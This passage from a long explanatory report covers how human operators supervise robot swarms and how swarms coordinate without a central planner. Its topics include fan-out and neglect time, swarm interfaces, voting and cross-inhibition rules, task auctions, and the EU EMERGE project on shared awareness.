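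The formula leaves out the time an operator needs to switch between robots. An operator who turns to a new robot first has to work out where it is and what went wrong. If this takes one minute and the repair takes another, a robot with a neglect time of nine minutes allows a fan-out of only 5.5 instead of 10. Waymo's remote workers answer requests and do not watch particular cars continuously, so they may face this delay each time.

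Cummings and Mitchell studied these delays in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), using a simulation of one operator supervising several drones. They counted the time that drones spent waiting while the operator reoriented, dealt with other drones or failed to notice that a drone needed attention. Including these waits lowered the predicted number of drones one operator could handle by up to 67%, and loss of situation awareness was the largest source of delay.

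The formula also assumes that machines need help at convenient times and do not affect one another. Neither assumption held in San Francisco, where requests came in bunches and one stopped car could stop the cars behind it. In the warehouse, a robot that has run without trouble for 26 minutes can get stuck behind a jammed one, so its neglect time depends on its neighbours. A fan-out measured with five well-spaced robots may be much too high for 20 crowded ones. Even a correct average does not show how many machines one person can supervise in the worst hour, when operators matter most.

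### Commanding the group by goal or area

If an operator has to instruct each robot separately, the operator's workload grows with the number of robots. The operator can avoid this by instructing the group as a whole, for example by marking an area to search and letting the robots divide the work among themselves.

*Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (Meyer, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of this kind. The operator draws on a map, using blue for areas to explore and green for areas to avoid. Software turns the drawing into an importance score for each location. Each robot then plans its own route so that the group spends time in each area in proportion to its importance.

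To do this, each robot compares the importance map with a map of where the group has recently been. The software breaks both maps into simple waves and adds up the squared differences between them, weighting broad patterns more than fine detail. The robot then chooses movements that reduce the total. Robots share summaries of where they have been, but one that loses contact can keep exploring from the same importance map. If robots drop out, the operator does not have to redraw anything. A separate program on each robot steers it around obstacles.

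Meyer and colleagues demonstrated the method with up to 50 simulated robots and with a smaller team in the field. They also built a version with a touch surface that creates friction under the finger, so an operator on foot could feel where buildings were without looking down. In these demonstrations, one drawing could direct groups of different sizes, which reduces the effort of giving a command. The demonstrations did not compare operators' workload with that of operators using other systems, and someone still has to notice when the group is searching the wrong place.

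### When waiting helps

A swarm can do better if the operator waits before intervening, whereas fan-out assumes that a neglected machine does worse as time passes. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues named this benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence" in their 2012 paper *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*. Members of a swarm adjust to one another gradually, so a new command can interrupt them before they have settled, and a second correction can then make the disorder worse.

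Giving a command earlier can also make a swarm arrive later. Suppose a swarm moves towards its goal at a speed, in metres per second, equal to a tenth of the remaining distance. It is heading for a point 100 metres away when the operator decides to send it to a point 50 metres away on the same line. If the operator changes the goal immediately, the swarm slows down as it approaches and takes about 39 seconds to get within a metre. If the operator waits seven seconds, the swarm travels faster towards the distant goal and is already at the 50-metre point when the new command arrives.

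This example is unusually favourable to waiting, because the new goal lies on the way to the old one. But Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues proved in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014) that the effect exists for a broad class of mathematical swarm models, and showed how to calculate the best time to give a command. In a follow-up experiment in 2015, human operators learned to give commands close to the best time. They did better when the display showed how close the robots were to agreement, which is hard to judge by watching moving dots.

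Operators cannot always wait for a swarm to settle before intervening. They should act at once if robots are heading for a fire or a car is blocking an ambulance. They therefore need to know whether a swarm looks disorderly because it is still organising itself or because something has gone wrong.

### One commander and about 100 robots

DARPA, the US military's research agency, field-tested one-person control of robot swarms in its OFFSET programme. Teams sent drones and ground robots into mock towns at army training sites to find and isolate targets. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports measurements from the last exercise, held in 2021. The commander chose tactics for groups of robots instead of steering them one by one.

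The researchers used body-worn sensors and an algorithm to estimate the commander's workload from several components, such as mental effort and speech. The estimates often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. The researchers concluded that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 mixed robots on realistic missions.

That conclusion is narrow. The commander belonged to the team that had developed the system, and so probably knew it much better than an ordinary operator would. Other people at the site looked after safety and equipment, so the exercise took more than one person to run. It also did not include commanders with 20 or 50 robots for comparison, so it could not show how workload rises with the number of robots. The result does show that the limits of individual control, such as the fan-out of 10 in the power cut, do not apply when most commands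 go to groups.

### When several operators share a swarm

Adding operators brings more attention to the machines, but their orders can conflict. Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli (2021), in *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction*, built an interface that lets several people direct the same simulated robots. If two of them send one robot to different places, it follows the last command. To help avoid conflicts, operators can also mark an object as theirs, and others cannot remove the mark.

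Twenty-eight students tested the interface in pairs. Each pair had nine robots and eight minutes to move six objects to a goal. Half the students tried different displays, and reported the best awareness and the most trust when the screen showed both labels on the robots and summary panels at the side. The other half tried different ways of communicating, and gave the best ratings for awareness and workload when they could both talk and see each other's commands on the screen.

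None of this significantly changed the number of points they scored, probably in part because most teams finished early, which left little room for a better interface to raise the score. Participants also improved with practice over their four attempts. The paper prints identical test results for the scores in both experiments, so one may be a copying error.

Another 20 students worked in ten pairs with displays that updated at different rates. Pairs took longest when both members saw a new image every 2.25 seconds, and were fastest when both saw one every quarter of a second. When only one member had the slow display, that person reported less trust in the system and poorer information about the robots, but understood the teammate's actions about as well, since the voice channel was unaffected. Four of the 20 preferred two slow displays to one slow and one fast, which suggests that some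 operators value seeing the same picture as a colleague, even though pairs took longest that way.

### What an operator knows and what an operator feels

Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, measured awareness directly while 31 people used a tablet to guide 20 simulated robots towards a target in five-minute tasks. Participants marked dangerous areas for the robots to avoid and swiped to push trapped robots. The screen went blank twice in each task, and they answered questions such as where the robots were and how many would soon be lost. Each participant did three tasks, with scattered, moving or spreading hazards, and then repeated them.

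In the second round, people who answered more questions correctly also brought the centre of the swarm closer to the target (the correlation between score and distance was −0.61). Participants' ratings of their awareness did not predict their results in this way. The correlation between measured and self-rated awareness was −0.51. Taken at face value, this means people who felt more aware tended to know less, although the paper's text describes the two measures as agreeing. Either way, asking operators whether they feel in control is a poor substitute for testing what they know.

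The researchers focused on the second round partly because it had more significant correlations, so the −0.61 may overstate the strength of the relationship. The correlation also cannot show whether awareness improved the results or a compact, successful swarm was easier to describe. Practice had mixed effects. With scattered hazards, the typical distance from the target fell from 7.8 to 2.5 metres between rounds, but with moving hazards it rose from 2.4 to 9.5 metres.

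*Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), a second paper on the same participants, reports how much of the swarm reached the target. At least one robot finished within 12 metres of it in 98% of the tasks, the centre of the swarm in 67%, and the farthest robot in only 19%. A single robot can find a chemical leak, but carrying 20 boxes takes more than one. The robots could search without help, and no comparison group used a different interface or none, so the study does not show how much the operators or the tablet contributed.

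The way a swarm moves also affects whether people want to work with it. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (Miyauchi, Groß and Chen, 2026), 90 people watched groups of ten simulated robots search for a hidden area. The researchers varied the robots' speed, their spacing and how long a robot that found the area spent telling its neighbours where it was before going there. Observers rated the swarm as warmer (friendlier or more cooperative) when robots shared the location for longer, and as more competent when the robots kept farther apart. Speed affected neither rating.

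These impressions predicted which teams the observers preferred much better than the teams' results did. On a common scale, the effect was 0.92 for perceived competence, 0.74 for perceived warmth and 0.12 for the time the team took. Some of the gap may arise because the same person gave all three ratings within moments, so a general liking for one team could have raised them all. In a second experiment, 16 people each controlled one robot in the swarm. They still distinguished warm from cold and competent from incompetent teams, but their ratings were less extreme, and the researchers did not ask which team they preferred. If real operators choose as the observers did, a company that lets them pick a control program may get the one that looks most helpful rather than the fastest one.

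### Exploiting cooperative machines, and blaming them

People who share space with machines also respond to how the machines treat them. *Algorithm Exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with economic games in which two players do well if both cooperate, but one can often gain by exploiting the other's cooperation. Participants expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, but they cooperated less with the AI and exploited it more.

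The games involved small sums and no physical danger, so they do not show how often drivers would cut in front of a robotaxi. They do reveal a weakness in a common safety design. If a warehouse robot always gives way, a hurried worker may learn to walk straight at it, and the robot will spend much of its day waiting. The worker understands the robot's rule and takes advantage of it, so the problem is not a clash of conventions. A later study by Karpus and colleagues, published in 2025, found the difference between human and AI partners in the United States but not in Japan, where people treated the two much more alike. How readily a machine gives way may therefore need to be tested locally.

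In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked participants to assign blame for imagined crashes in which a person and an automated system shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had made errors, they blamed the machine less. An operator could therefore take most of the blame for a failure that the machine's maker helped to cause.

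Longin, Bahrami and Deroy found a less consistent attitude in *Intelligence Brings Responsibility* (2023). Their 940 participants judged a driver who had used either an AI assistant or a simple navigation aid. Participants described the AI assistant as a tool but still held it partly responsible for what happened. They did not hold the simple aid responsible. Both studies used short written stories with one driver and one machine. A San Francisco jam involves hundreds of cars, a remote worker who may have seen each car for a minute, and managers who set the number of workers on duty.

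## How does a swarm coordinate without a central planner?

An operator can direct twenty robots by goal or area only if the robots settle the details among themselves. In a swarm, they do this by following simple rules, many of which engineers borrowed from ants, bees and birds. Each rule deals with some coordination failures but not others, so a working swarm may need several at once.

### Marks left in the environment

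An ant returning from food leaves a chemical trail that other ants follow. Biologists call this stigmergy, coordination through changes agents make to their surroundings. The ants do not have to meet, because the trail remains after the ant has left. Researchers have built robots that lay trails of chemicals, alcohol or heat, and others that mark a virtual map.

In a simple version, each robot marks the route it has just finished, and robots choosing a route favour the one with stronger marks. The marks fade, so old information loses influence. Suppose the warehouse has two routes to the loading doors, with round trips of two and four minutes, and ten robots use each. Every trip adds one unit to the route's trail, and each trail loses 10% of its strength per minute. The short route gains 5 units a minute and the long one 2.5, so the trails level off at 50 and 25 units, where fading cancels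 out the new marks. If robots now choose routes in proportion to trail strength, two-thirds of them take the short one. Its trail grows, and by the time the trails level off again, 80% of the robots choose the faster route, although none of them has compared the two.

Marks help when one robot has information that another lacks. A robot that finds an aisle blocked can leave a mark that repels others, and a robot that was out of radio range at the time can still read it ten minutes later. Designers have to choose how fast these warnings fade. A warning that fades by 10% a minute loses half its strength in about seven minutes. If it faded much more slowly, robots would keep avoiding the aisle long after an operator had cleared it.

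The same feedback can also cause crowding, because trails keep drawing robots to the shortest route after it has filled up. To reduce crowding, designers can have robots leave repelling marks wherever they had to wait. A newly opened route has no marks and attracts no robots, so designers can also send a few robots along random routes. But marks coordinate robots only if all the robots interpret them the same way, which Mathbot and FrescoBot on Wikipedia did not.

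### Spacing and alignment rules

Flocking rules determine how each robot moves relative to its neighbours. In 1987 the computer-graphics researcher Craig Reynolds used three such rules to animate flocks of simulated birds that had no leader. Each bird steers away from neighbours that are too close, matches the average speed and direction of those around it, and steers towards the middle of the nearby group.

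Robots match their neighbours' speeds through repeated small corrections. Suppose one robot moves at 1 metre per second and its neighbour at 2, and at each update each robot shifts its speed a quarter of the way towards the other's. After one update they move at 1.25 and 1.75 metres per second, so the difference has halved. After four updates it is about 6 centimetres per second.

These rules reduce collisions and bunching among robots that travel the same way, but they do not get robots A and B past each other. If one heads north and the other south at the same speed, their average velocity is zero, so matching that average brings both to a stop. A better rule for the warehouse would have each robot align only with robots going roughly its own way and steer around the rest. The robots would still need to agree on which side to pass.

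Flocking also gets harder as a swarm becomes larger and faster, as Oğuz (2025) explains in *Resilient coordination in aerial robot swarms*. Sensors are noisy, messages arrive late and one drone can hide another from view, so the situation may change before neighbours have adjusted to one another. For example, if each drone in a line takes 0.2 seconds to respond to the one in front, the tenth drone behind the leader responds to a sudden stop two seconds later. At 15 metres per second, it has flown 30 metres by then, whereas a small laboratory robot moving at 1 centimetre per second would have gone 2 centimetres. Success with slow laboratory robots is therefore weak evidence that a method will work for fast drones outdoors.

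### Division of labour by thresholds

A group can also fail because too many robots do one job while another goes undone. Ant colonies avoid this without a central planner. Biologists explain how with response thresholds, an idea that *Lower Bounds for Dynamic Distributed Task Allocation* (2020) dates to the 1970s. Each task gives off a stimulus, which grows while no ant does the task. Each ant has its own threshold for that task and tends to start work when the stimulus exceeds it.

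In a common version of the model, the probability that an agent responds is

P = s²/(s² + θ²),

where s is the strength of the stimulus and θ (theta) is the agent's threshold. When s equals θ, the probability is one half. At s = 5, a robot with θ = 1 responds with probability 25/26, or 0.96. A robot with θ = 5 responds with probability 0.5, and one with θ = 10 with probability 25/125, or 0.2. In the warehouse, s could grow with the number of boxes waiting at a door.

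Suppose two robots have a threshold of 1 for clearing a door and the other eighteen have a threshold of 10. At s = 2, the formula predicts that on average 1.6 of the specialists and 0.7 of the others respond, or 2.3 robots in total. If both specialists break down, the pile grows until s reaches about 3.8, when an average of 2.3 of the remaining eighteen respond. Nobody has to notice the breakdown or reassign the job, though boxes wait longer.

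If twenty robots all had a threshold of 5, a similar number would go to the door, about 2.8 on average at s = 2. But these could be any of the twenty, including robots at the far end of the building. When thresholds differ, mostly the same robots take the job each time, which reduces travel and switching.

The model came from observations of real ants. According to *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013), Eric Bonabeau and his colleagues used it to reproduce the division of labour in the ant genus *Pheidole*. Small workers have a low threshold for tending the brood and do most of that work, while large workers have a high threshold and help only when the need is urgent.

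Robots that start out identical can still become specialists. *Web Mining using Artificial Ant Colonies* (2014) describes a version in which an ant that completes a task lowers its own threshold for that task, so it becomes more likely to do it again. But a robot that has learned to serve one door may be slow to move when the work shifts to another. Kazakova and colleagues have studied one remedy, letting robots gradually forget the thresholds they have learned.

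Thresholds are difficult to set. *Evolving division of labor in a response threshold model* (2023) shows that a designer can choose thresholds that divide two tasks perfectly for a limited time, but that it is hard to keep the division perfect once the system settles. Robots must also be able to sense the stimulus. *Lower Bounds for Dynamic Distributed Task Allocation* assumes that every agent has complete information about demand, but a warehouse robot three aisles away would need a message or a mark to know about a pile of boxes at the door.

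### Recruiting in proportion to quality

Thresholds spread robots over several jobs, but sometimes the whole group has to make the same choice, such as which of two sites to use. Each robot may have seen only one of the sites and measured it poorly. Honeybees face this problem when a swarm looks for a new nest, and scouts advertise better sites for longer.

Robots can copy this method. Each robot stores one option in memory, called its opinion, and advertises it for a time proportional to the option's measured quality. The robot then picks one of the messages it receives at random and adopts the opinion in it. Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo analysed this process, called the weighted voter model, in *Self-Organized Collective Decision Making*.

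Suppose option A has a quality of 1.0, option B has 0.8, and half the robots hold each opinion. For every 100 messages in favour of A there are 80 in favour of B, so after one round of copying about 100/180, or 56%, of the robots hold opinion A. In general, if a share x of the robots favours A, the share after the next round is

x′ = 1.0x / (1.0x + 0.8(1 − x)).

Each round multiplies the ratio of A supporters to B supporters by 1.0/0.8 = 1.25. After ten rounds the ratio is 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3 to 1, so about 90% of the robots favour A. Progress is slower when the options are closer in quality.

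| Rounds of copying | Share for A when B's quality is 0.8 | Share for A when B's quality is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 56% | 51% |
| 5 | 75% | 56% |
| 10 | 90% | 63% |
| 20 | 99% | 74% |

The figures are averages for a very large group whose members mix freely. In a small group, chance can give the worse option an early lead. If robots with the same opinion cluster together, they mostly receive messages they already agree with, and the group can stay split.

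### A choice by 100 robots

Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues (2016) tested a faster variant in *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots*. A Kilobot is a robot 3.3 centimetres wide that moves on vibrating motors at up to 1 centimetre per second and sends infrared messages over about 20 centimetres. The researchers placed 100 of them in an arena 190 centimetres long, with a site at each end, one twice as good as the other. Half the robots started out favouring each site. Each robot visited the site it favoured, measured the site's quality, and returned to the middle to advertise it. Before setting off again, it adopted the majority opinion among itself and its neighbours instead of copying one neighbour.

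The better site won a broad majority in all 20 of the 90-minute runs. The swarm almost never reached complete agreement, probably because some robots had failed or moved badly. The researchers limited the group whose opinions each robot counted to either 5 or 25 robots. With the limit of 25, groups averaged about nine robots, and the swarm reached 90% agreement in 55 to 69 minutes. With the limit of 5, it took 66 to 80 minutes.

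A swarm agrees faster when each robot follows the majority of a larger sample of neighbours, because taking the majority amplifies a lead. When 60% of robots favour one option, a random sample of five has a majority for it 68% of the time, and a sample of nine 73% of the time. This amplifies a lead for the wrong option just as much, so the swarm may settle on it before better information has spread. Valentini and his co-authors found in mathematical models that the majority rule was faster than copying one neighbour but less accurate. *Studying speed-accuracy trade-offs in best-of-n collective decision-making through heterogeneous mean-field modeling* (2023) similarly found that sparsely connected groups could choose more accurately than densely connected ones.

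The 20 successes came from an easy version of the problem. The sites differed greatly in quality, and the robots did not have to judge them because beacons under the arena sent them the quality as a number. The experiment does show that the method works on real robots, although they took about three times as long as the model predicted. The researchers suspect that the robots got in each other's way and so did not mix well. Movement helps mixing when the robots have enough room. In *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a kilobot swarm* (2023), moving Kilobots reached levels of agreement close to those in a model where every robot could communicate with every other.

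### Quorums

A swarm whose robots advertise options also needs a way to stop deliberating. Some designs use a quorum, the level of support at which a robot commits to an option and starts acting on it. Suppose a robot collects ten messages and commits if at least eight favour the same option. When 90% of the swarm favours A, the robot commits to A with probability 0.93. When the swarm is still evenly split, the robot commits prematurely to one option or the other with probability 0.11.

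Requiring 16 messages out of 20 keeps the same 80% quorum but cuts the risk of committing in a split swarm to about 1%. The robot needs twice as many messages, so the decision takes longer. Raising the quorum also makes a premature choice less likely, but a swarm with a few broken or badly placed robots may never reach a very high quorum. In the Kilobot runs, the swarm would almost never have reached a quorum of 100%.

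A quorum also guards against the mistake Tambe's simulated helicopters made when they took silence for agreement, because a robot acts only after receiving positive reports from others. The robot can still be wrong about what the others favour, since they may have changed their opinions after reporting.

### Cross-inhibition

Simple copying can fail to produce agreement when some updates come from a robot's own poor reading, a corrupted message, or a neighbour that never changes its opinion. Suppose two options are equally good, 60% of robots favour A, and 5% of updates are random. Copying leaves A's lead unchanged on average, but the random updates shrink it by 5% a round. Half the lead is gone after about 14 rounds, and the swarm drifts back towards an even split.

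Honeybees have a stop signal that inhibits scouts advertising a rival site, and roboticists have turned it into a rule called cross-inhibition. When a robot with one opinion receives a message supporting the other, it becomes uncommitted and stops advertising. Only uncommitted robots adopt an opinion from a neighbour.

The rule strengthens a lead even when the options are equally good. If 60% of the robots are committed to A and 40% to B, an A robot meets a contrary message 40% of the time and a B robot 60% of the time. Each side therefore loses 24% of the whole swarm (0.6 × 0.4), which leaves A with 36% and B with 16%. Because the same loss is a larger share of the smaller side, A's share of the committed robots rises from 60% to 69%. After another round, in which uncommitted robots also join the sides, A's share is 75%.

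*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025) compared copying with cross-inhibition in mathematical models, simulations and 24 experiments with 50 Kilobots. When the worse option had 92% of the better one's quality, copying produced a stable majority only if at most about 5% of updates came from outside influences. Cross-inhibition still produced a clear majority when about 17% or 40% did, depending on how robots responded to those influences. The experiments with real robots followed the same trends.

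Cross-inhibition can produce a clear majority for the worse option. Copying was usually more accurate when nothing disturbed the exchange of opinions, so a designer who can wait may prefer it. Larger swarms made fewer mistakes with cross-inhibition because chance mattered less. In simulation, 250 robots took about as long to decide as 50, but the simulation left out physical obstruction between robots, which probably slowed the 100 Kilobots. Moderate disturbance also sometimes helped, because it made agreement on the worse option unstable.

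Cross-inhibition suits the warehouse's passing rule. Left and right are equally good, so the robots mainly need to agree, and neither side can win a majority by being better. A swarm could settle on one side within a few rounds. That would prevent the jam between makers A and B if both makers' robots could exchange cross-inhibition messages and change their rule. Even a 90% majority would leave frequent clashes, so the last few robots would have to adopt the majority rule too.

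### Task auctions

In an auction, robots bid for tasks, and each task goes to the robot that can do it best. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes a method that needs no central auctioneer to collect the bids. In this method, the consensus-based bundle algorithm, each robot bids for a sequence of tasks and compares bids with its neighbours.

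The robot first builds its bundle. It calculates how much each available task would add to the value of its current plan, taking travel into account. It picks the task that adds most, ignoring any for which it knows of a higher bid, and repeats these steps until the bundle is full. It then sends its neighbours a list of the highest bid it knows for each task and who made it. If the lists show that another robot has outbid it for a task, it drops that task and every task it added later, because it valued the later ones on the assumption that it would also do the lost one. For example, a box at door 3 may have been a good choice only because the robot was already going to door 2. The robot then fills the gaps with new bids, and the process ends when no list changes.

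If the robots agree on the final list, each task is assigned to one robot. This addresses duplicated and forgotten work. It can also use the different abilities of a mixed fleet, since a faster or closer robot bids more.

Under certain assumptions, the algorithm also guarantees an assignment worth at least half the highest possible total. To see how a team can lose nearly half of that total, suppose robot 1 can earn 10 points for box X or 9 for box Y, robot 2 can earn 9 for X and nothing for Y, and each has time for one box. Robot 1 bids 10 for X and wins, so robot 2 earns nothing and the team gets 10 points. If robot 1 had taken Y and left X to robot 2, the team would have got 18. As the 9s rise towards 10, the auction's result falls towards 50% of the best possible total.

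The main assumption is that tasks have diminishing returns (submodularity), meaning that adding a task to a list is never worth more than adding it to a shorter part of the same list. This often fails in practice, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025). For example, if a crate needs two robots to lift it, sending the first is worth nothing until the second comes, so neither has a reason to bid. Without diminishing returns, the guarantee no longer holds and the robots may not reach agreement. The guarantee also covers only the values the robots calculate, so a robot that underestimates its travel time can win a job it should not get.

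Researchers have found ways to work around these limits. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) uses the algorithm to divide observations among satellites. The scores in that problem do not strictly have diminishing returns, so the method adjusts the bids to make agreement possible. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) has robots bid for groups of neighbouring tasks instead of single ones. This method's typical result was 13 to 16 percentage points closer to the optimum than the original algorithm's, and it needed fewer rounds. Grouping helps because a robot that wins one task usually wins the nearby tasks too.

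Robots also have to receive one another's bids. In *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*, Johnson, Ponda and colleagues (2011) extended a version of the auction to robots that do not bid in fixed rounds. In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) tested that kind of auction and five other methods in simulation, with four robots and usually ten targets. As more messages were lost, the auction stopped reliably producing a stable, usable assignment. In one method that kept working, each robot calculates a complete assignment from the information it has instead of bidding, in effect running its own small planner.

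### Temporary leaders

Some researchers who helped develop leaderless swarms now want to add leaders. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), Zhu, Oguz and colleagues concede that swarm behaviour is "difficult or impossible to design analytically". A programmer writes rules for one robot to get a result from the whole group, and often finds suitable rules only by long trial and error. Combining two behaviours that work separately is also hard, and a leaderless group can take too long to decide. Their view deserves some weight because one of them, Marco Dorigo, also worked on the experiments with 50 and 100 Kilobots.

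One proposal is a hierarchy that the robots build themselves. Every robot starts as the leader, or "brain", of a group of one and holds a map of the formation it should build. When two groups meet, each tries to recruit the other, and if they agree, one leader gives up its role. Robots send sensor readings up the resulting tree and receive movement instructions from the robot above them. The leader does not have to contact every member, because each robot communicates only with those directly above and below it. A robot can briefly depart from its instructions to get around a small obstacle.

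The researchers tested this with up to 12 real robots, a mix of drones and small wheeled robots. The groups formed a hierarchy from scattered positions, crossed a field of obstacles, moved through a narrowing passage, chose the larger of two openings, and split up to find a missing robot. The robots attempted each mission at least five times in real trials and succeeded every time. To choose an opening, they voted based on the openings' sizes, and the first robot to propose the winning opening became the new leader.

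In simulation, groups of up to 125 robots always formed the intended hierarchy within the time limit. About 5% of trials ran out of time with 125 to 220 robots, and about 20% did with 220 to 250, so the method in its present form has a size limit. Among the real robots, the failure of a drone could also cut off the ground robots below it in the hierarchy.

These results show that a swarm can use leaders without fixing in advance which robot leads, but not how much worse a leaderless swarm would do on the same missions. Zhu and colleagues say the main strengths of leaderless designs are that they don't depend on any particular robot and can grow without overloading one. Their hierarchy tries to preserve these strengths by making every robot replaceable, including the leader. In the warehouse, a leader could reserve an aisle for one direction of traffic with a single decision instead of many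 rounds of messages. Operators might also find it easier to question one robot about the group's plan than to infer it from the movements of twenty.

### Deliberate differences between robots

Another proposal keeps the robots equal in rank but makes them behave differently. Even robots of the same model vary a little, because batteries age and motors wear. In *Temperament Engineering*, Hunt (2026) suggests that designers choose such differences deliberately. He borrows five traits from research on animals: boldness, exploration, activity, aggressiveness and sociability. Each robot would have a setting between 0 and 1 for every trait, and the designer would plan how the settings vary across the swarm.

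A setting can also change with circumstances. Hunt's formula for this is

τ = τ₀ + β(c − c̄),

where τ (tau) is the robot's current setting, τ₀ its normal setting, c something it measures, c̄ the expected value of that measurement, and β how strongly it reacts. Suppose a robot has a normal activity of 0.6, an expected battery charge of 50% and a β of 0.5. With a charge of 90% its activity is 0.8, and with 10% it falls to 0.4, so it saves energy before it gets stranded.

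Aggressiveness here means how readily a robot claims the right of way. Differences in aggressiveness could help in the aisle where an A robot and a B robot have stopped face to face. If they can compare settings, the less aggressive one backs up, and they do not need a common rule about left and right. Two robots with the same setting would still be stuck, so identical machines are a disadvantage here.

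Hunt cites studies in which mixed groups did better than uniform ones, though he ran no experiments for the proposal. In simulated patrols, a group of mostly attentive robots with a single explorer beat uniform groups once the robots shared what they found. Mixed groups also did better at tracing a smell to its source in turbulent air. He calls the evidence "scattered" and notes that most studies vary only one trait.

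To show that diversity itself helps a swarm, a study has to compare the mixed swarm with the best uniform one. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026), a review, reports that a swarm responded better as the proportion of faster members rose. That may show only that fast robots are useful, in which case an all-fast swarm would do better still. Hunt cites a result that does support diversity, in which a mixed swarm beat every uniform swarm tested at gathering in one place.

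Hunt expects diversity to help most where there is no central planner, because a range of behaviours prepared in advance can partly replace a planner's ability to adapt the whole group, which a leaderless swarm lacks. He concedes that designers cannot accurately predict where robots with different temperaments will go or which of them will meet, so he recommends simulating the swarm and rehearsing the whole mission before using it. An operator could roughly predict one robot's behaviour from a setting such as "boldness = 0.2", but would still need those rehearsals to know what twenty robots will do together.

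## What is shared awareness, and does sharing more information help?

A robot that follows a trail or bids for a box senses only a few metres around it, so it cannot easily tell whether it is helping the swarm. Nor can an operator learn the state of the whole group by querying one robot. Deroy and colleagues propose to address both problems with shared awareness, meaning selected information that the agents hold in common.

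### Information held between agents

Deroy and colleagues argue that the machines need not be conscious because, according to most theories, the main function of consciousness is to bring information together inside one organism so that it can settle on a single course of action. Two robots in an aisle have a different problem, because each needs information that is inside the other. Consciousness would not be enough to solve that problem, since two conscious people who meet in a corridor still sometimes step to the same side.

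Every agent that takes part in shared awareness has the same access to it, whereas a conscious experience is private. A swarm could hold a map of a whole factory floor even if no robot has seen more than a corner. Shared awareness can also be temporary, with agents sharing information when another machine comes close or when they take on a common goal, and stopping afterwards. It is also selective, so a robot might send its position to other robots, its battery level to the operator, and its confidence in its own readings to the people who use it. Deroy and colleagues compare this to "selective telepathy".

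In the warehouse, an A robot and a B robot that come within a few metres of each other could exchange their positions, their directions and the side on which each plans to pass. They do not need each other's battery levels or a map of aisles that neither will use. The exchange would reveal the coming jam, but one robot would still have to change sides, and knowing both plans does not determine which one should. The proposal also does not explain how a machine can tell which information is relevant before it knows what the other machine will do. It is a short argument without an experiment, so the evidence has to come from other work.

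Fernandez-Cortizas, Perez-Saura and colleagues (2024), in *The Landscape of Collective Awareness in multi-robot systems*, searched a database that returned up to 517 publications and found no agreed definition of collective awareness. Most works that used the term did not define it. Their definition requires that each agent has some awareness of itself, its surroundings and its goal, that agents can communicate, and that the system combines their reports into new knowledge. By this standard, swarms have only partial collective awareness, because each member knows little about the whole.

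The University of Sheffield's *Swarm Awareness project* used the term more narrowly, for a swarm's ability to measure its own state, such as its size or the share of robots committed to one option. A robot that counts messages towards a quorum does a simple version of this. Robots may get different counts, so the swarm may also need a way to agree on whether it has reached a decision.

### How EMERGE measures awareness

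EMERGE, an EU-funded research project to which Deroy and her co-authors belong, calls shared awareness "collaborative awareness". The project runs from 1 October 2022 to 30 September 2026, according to AIODP's *Emergent Awareness from Minimal Collectives*, a page on a European portal for AI research. It set out to show that collaborative awareness can arise among simple agents without a common language or a protocol agreed in advance.

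The project divides awareness into five dimensions. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) defines each by the kind of information a system can use to guide its actions. The warehouse examples in the table are invented.

| Dimension | Information the system can use | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Distance, direction and position | A robot finds its way to door 3 |
| Temporal | Order, duration and change | A robot predicts when an aisle will be clear |
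| Self-awareness | Its own physical state | A robot detects that a wheel is slipping |
| Metacognitive | The quality of its own processing | A robot asks for help when it cannot identify a box |
| Agentive | Possible actions and their effects | A robot backs up when it sees that it cannot pass |

Nobody can measure awareness directly. Bacciu, Ambriola and colleagues (2024), in *EMERGE*, therefore propose comparing a system's performance on a task with and without a particular ability, using measures such as speed or robustness. For example, if the warehouse robots delivered 120 boxes an hour when they could not detect their own faults and 130 when they could, fault detection would add 10 boxes an hour.

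That figure depends on the task as much as on the robots. On a day without faults, the same ability would be worth nothing, and it might slightly lower the box count if the checks slowed the robots down. An ability would also score zero if the robots' program ignored the information it supplied. The comparison measures how useful the information is to these robots, not how much of it they have. Engineers also can't find the combined value of several abilities by adding up their separate values, because one ability may make another less useful.

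Bacciu and colleagues planned three demonstrations. The first was a soft, squid-like robot whose tentacles would learn to swim together while exchanging little or no explicit information. The second was a warehouse swarm that people could use out of the box. In the third, which comes closest to the problem of makers A and B, robots from different companies would fill shop shelves alongside people without exchanging information directly with one another.

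CORDIS's *Emergent awareness from minimal collectives*, a progress report on the European Commission's website for research results, covers work up to 31 March 2025. By then the project had demonstrated its work in object handling, swarm logistics and soft-robot control. It had also run experiments on ethical risks with more than 3,000 people. For its planned computing system, it had developed over 30 "archetypes", small mathematical building blocks that process changing information and connect to one another.

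The progress report gives no performance figures for these demonstrations. It still presents collaboration without predefined protocols as a goal and does not describe robots from different companies achieving it. The report predates the last 18 months of the project, so it does not show whether EMERGE reached that goal.

### A map that robots build together

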